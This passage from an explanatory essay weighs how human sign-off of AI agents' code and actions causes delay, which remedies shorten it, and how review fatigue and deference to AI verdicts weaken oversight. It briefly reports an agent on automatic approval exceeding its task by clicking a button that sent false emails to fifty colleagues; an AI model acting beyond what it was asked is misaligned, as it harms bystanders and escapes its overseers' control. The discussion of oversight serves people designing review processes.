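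### Which remedy reduces which part of the delay

The remedies affect different parts of the delay, and each can change how carefully people review. The table applies them one at a time to the original 9-hour-30-minute task.

| Remedy | What it reduces | Effect on the example | Risk to scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer on call, 50% busy | Waiting due to absence | 2 h | Interrupted or hurried reading |
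| Five on call with one queue, 90% busy | Absence and congestion | 2 h 16 min | Reviewers who know the work less well |
| Fewer gates | Waiting and reading, at the gates removed | Saves 8 h 30 min per gate | Errors build up before anyone looks |
| Advance approval of a class of actions | Waiting and reading, for that class | 1 h if covered, 9 h 30 min if not | A harmful action passes as routine |
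| Two half-size requests | Reading per request | 9 h 30 min reviewed together, 17 h 30 min in turn | Nobody sees the whole |
| AI pre-review that halves reading | Reading, and congestion if reviewers are busy | 9 h 15 min | Reviewers defer to the AI's verdict |

On-call reviewers and shared pools save the most time without exempting anything from sign-off. But they are also the remedies with the least direct evidence, because none of Meta's trials tested paying people to be available. A pool probably also needs a rota, so that reviewers don't leave requests for each other to handle.

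Shortening the wait can make review less careful. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for designing software around agents, warns that review gets worse when requests are too frequent or come under time pressure. After noticing developers clicking "Approve" reflexively, Boonstra's team made some approval requests wait longer by setting quiet hours in the evenings and at weekends.

Fewer gates would be the natural response to that fatigue. *Agent-Native Applications* recommends requiring human review where judgment materially affects safety or usefulness, and letting routine work proceed within limits set beforehand. In the earlier task with five permission requests, cutting the gates to two would reduce the expected delay from 65 minutes to 26. It should also help reviewers stay attentive, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts rose.

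Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give a reason for caution about removing sign-offs. They cite an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need when they have to step in. Someone who sees one request a week may be rested but have little idea what the agent has been doing. Requiring fewer approvals could therefore improve attention to each request while weakening people's grasp of the work. The paper draws largely on studies of other kinds of automation and of chatbots, and does not measure how these two effects balance for agents.

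They also recommend deliberate friction, meaning points at which the interface makes people stop and think, and rotating reviewers to protect their attention. Friction adds little to the total time when most of that time is waiting. Doubling the review to an hour would lengthen the example from 9.5 hours to 10, or about 5%. But the on-call reviewer who is 50% busy would become 100% busy, and their backlog would grow without limit. An organisation that wants slower, more careful reviews and short waits therefore has to pay for more reviewers.

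With **advance approval**, a person decides once that an agent may, for example, update library versions if the tests pass, and later requests of that kind no longer wait for a decision. He and colleagues advise organisations to decide beforehand which pull requests can go without human review and to monitor which code people no longer see. The drawback is that the person approves a description of a class of actions without seeing each one, so a command to run a script may fit the description whatever the script does.

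Boonstra's team uses a narrower version for colleagues in different time zones. A reviewer reads the pull request and approves it on condition that the tests pass, which avoids a 12-hour wait for a second look. With a similar approval, the Monday pull request from the first section could have merged at 16:00 that day, after six hours instead of nearly 24. The reviewer would still have read the code for twenty minutes, but nobody would have checked the correction unless a test covered it.

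**Smaller requests** help if the reviewer takes them together or if they remove a round of corrections, but they add waits if each needs approval before the agent can start the next. When the team split Boonstra's oversized pull request into parts that depended on each other, one part was stuck with a reviewer in another time zone, and by the end of the week nobody could test the whole feature.

**AI pre-review** barely shortens the total time in the example, because 15 minutes is a small part of 9.5 hours. For an on-call reviewer who is 90% busy, however, halving the reading time would cut the mean wait from 4.5 hours to about 12 minutes. Boonstra's team attaches an AI-written guide to every pull request, listing what changed, what might break and how risky it looks. Such a guide can direct a reviewer's attention to the right place, but it can also keep them from looking elsewhere. Mitchell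 and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An organisation could reduce this effect by showing the AI's verdict only after the reviewer has recorded one, though this would lose some of the time saved.

Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, had it read every change. This is good evidence for adding AI review, because existing checks had missed those bugs. It is weak evidence for dropping human review, because the analysis covered only bugs that reached users and so can't show how many of the bugs that people caught would have been missed by the AI. The analysis also gives no figure for false alarms, which would take up reviewers' time.

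### What sign-off would have to catch

The split alone can't settle whether to remove sign-off altogether, because it doesn't include the time saved by preventing mistakes. Leaving aside the effects of delay, an on-call reviewer who is 50% busy uses an hour of paid time per request. If undoing a mistake takes two hours, sign-off has to prevent a mistake in every second request to break even. If undoing a mistake takes 200 hours, preventing one in every 200 requests is enough.

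Lopopolo uses the same comparison to argue for few gates. He writes that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the approach would be irresponsible where throughput is low, and that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without similar investment in tools and tests. His product was also a beta version used mostly inside OpenAI, where a fault probably did limited damage. He says the team doesn't yet know how well such a codebase holds together over several years.

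Mistakes are sometimes hard or impossible to correct. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work when an agent takes consequential, irreversible actions. It also concedes that oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the point of using agents. Boonstra gives a small example. An agent running with automatic approval was asked only to create a button. It then clicked the button, which connected it to an old email agent, and fifty colleagues received false messages that a later code review could not have recalled.

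Another argument for removing sign-off is that people catch too few mistakes to justify it, however fast it is. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of chess played by teams of humans and computers. Human partners once improved the computer's play, but as the programs got better, more of the losses came from human mistakes. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands supports the same argument for permission prompts, because its automatic mode blocked the commands far more often than testers did. That result is a reason to doubt quick approvals of single commands, but it doesn't show what a colleague would find in half an hour with a finished piece of work. The chess comparison is also limited, because software rarely gives as clear a result as a chess game does.

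An absence of incidents doesn't settle the question either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing the people who check them, and notes that this can continue for a long time before any particular failure gets through. An organisation could test for it by occasionally inserting requests that reviewers should refuse, as Anthropic did, and counting how many they catch.

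Some practitioners accept that review is the bottleneck and still want to keep it. *Theory of constraints, AI, and code review* uses Amdahl's law to argue for speeding up review, with the whole team spending less time generating code and more time finishing one pull request after another. It also predicts that teams that stop reading code will have to review prompts and design documents instead, so people would still review, but at an earlier stage. The Tailscale chief executive wants fewer layers of review, but warns against removing them without a replacement. He thinks each added layer makes reviewers less careful, because everyone expects somebody else to catch the fault. He would rather fix whatever allowed a mistake, so that reviewers never have to make the same comment twice.

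*The Final Bottleneck* raises an objection to removing human sign-off that gains in speed or accuracy would not answer. If machines cannot be accountable, people have to understand what they ship well enough to take responsibility for it. This supports human review with enough time to understand the work. It does not support quick approval of a change the approver hasn't read, which creates the appearance of accountability and involves nearly as much waiting.

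Agarwal and colleagues found the same range of positions when they analysed 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads about code review. They theorise that AI can make software better or worse depending on the team's expertise and how it organises review. As they acknowledge, public posts over-represent early adopters and people selling tools, so the posts show what people disagree about but not who is right. Much of the disagreement may come from people working under different conditions. *Agentic Code Review* (2026) contrasts a solo developer who has no users with a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. The solo developer can skip sign-off and lose little, because there is no colleague to wait for and nobody else to harm. On the team, a mistake may take days to find and affect people who had no part in the decision, so the half hour of reading is much easier to justify than the eight-hour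 wait before it.
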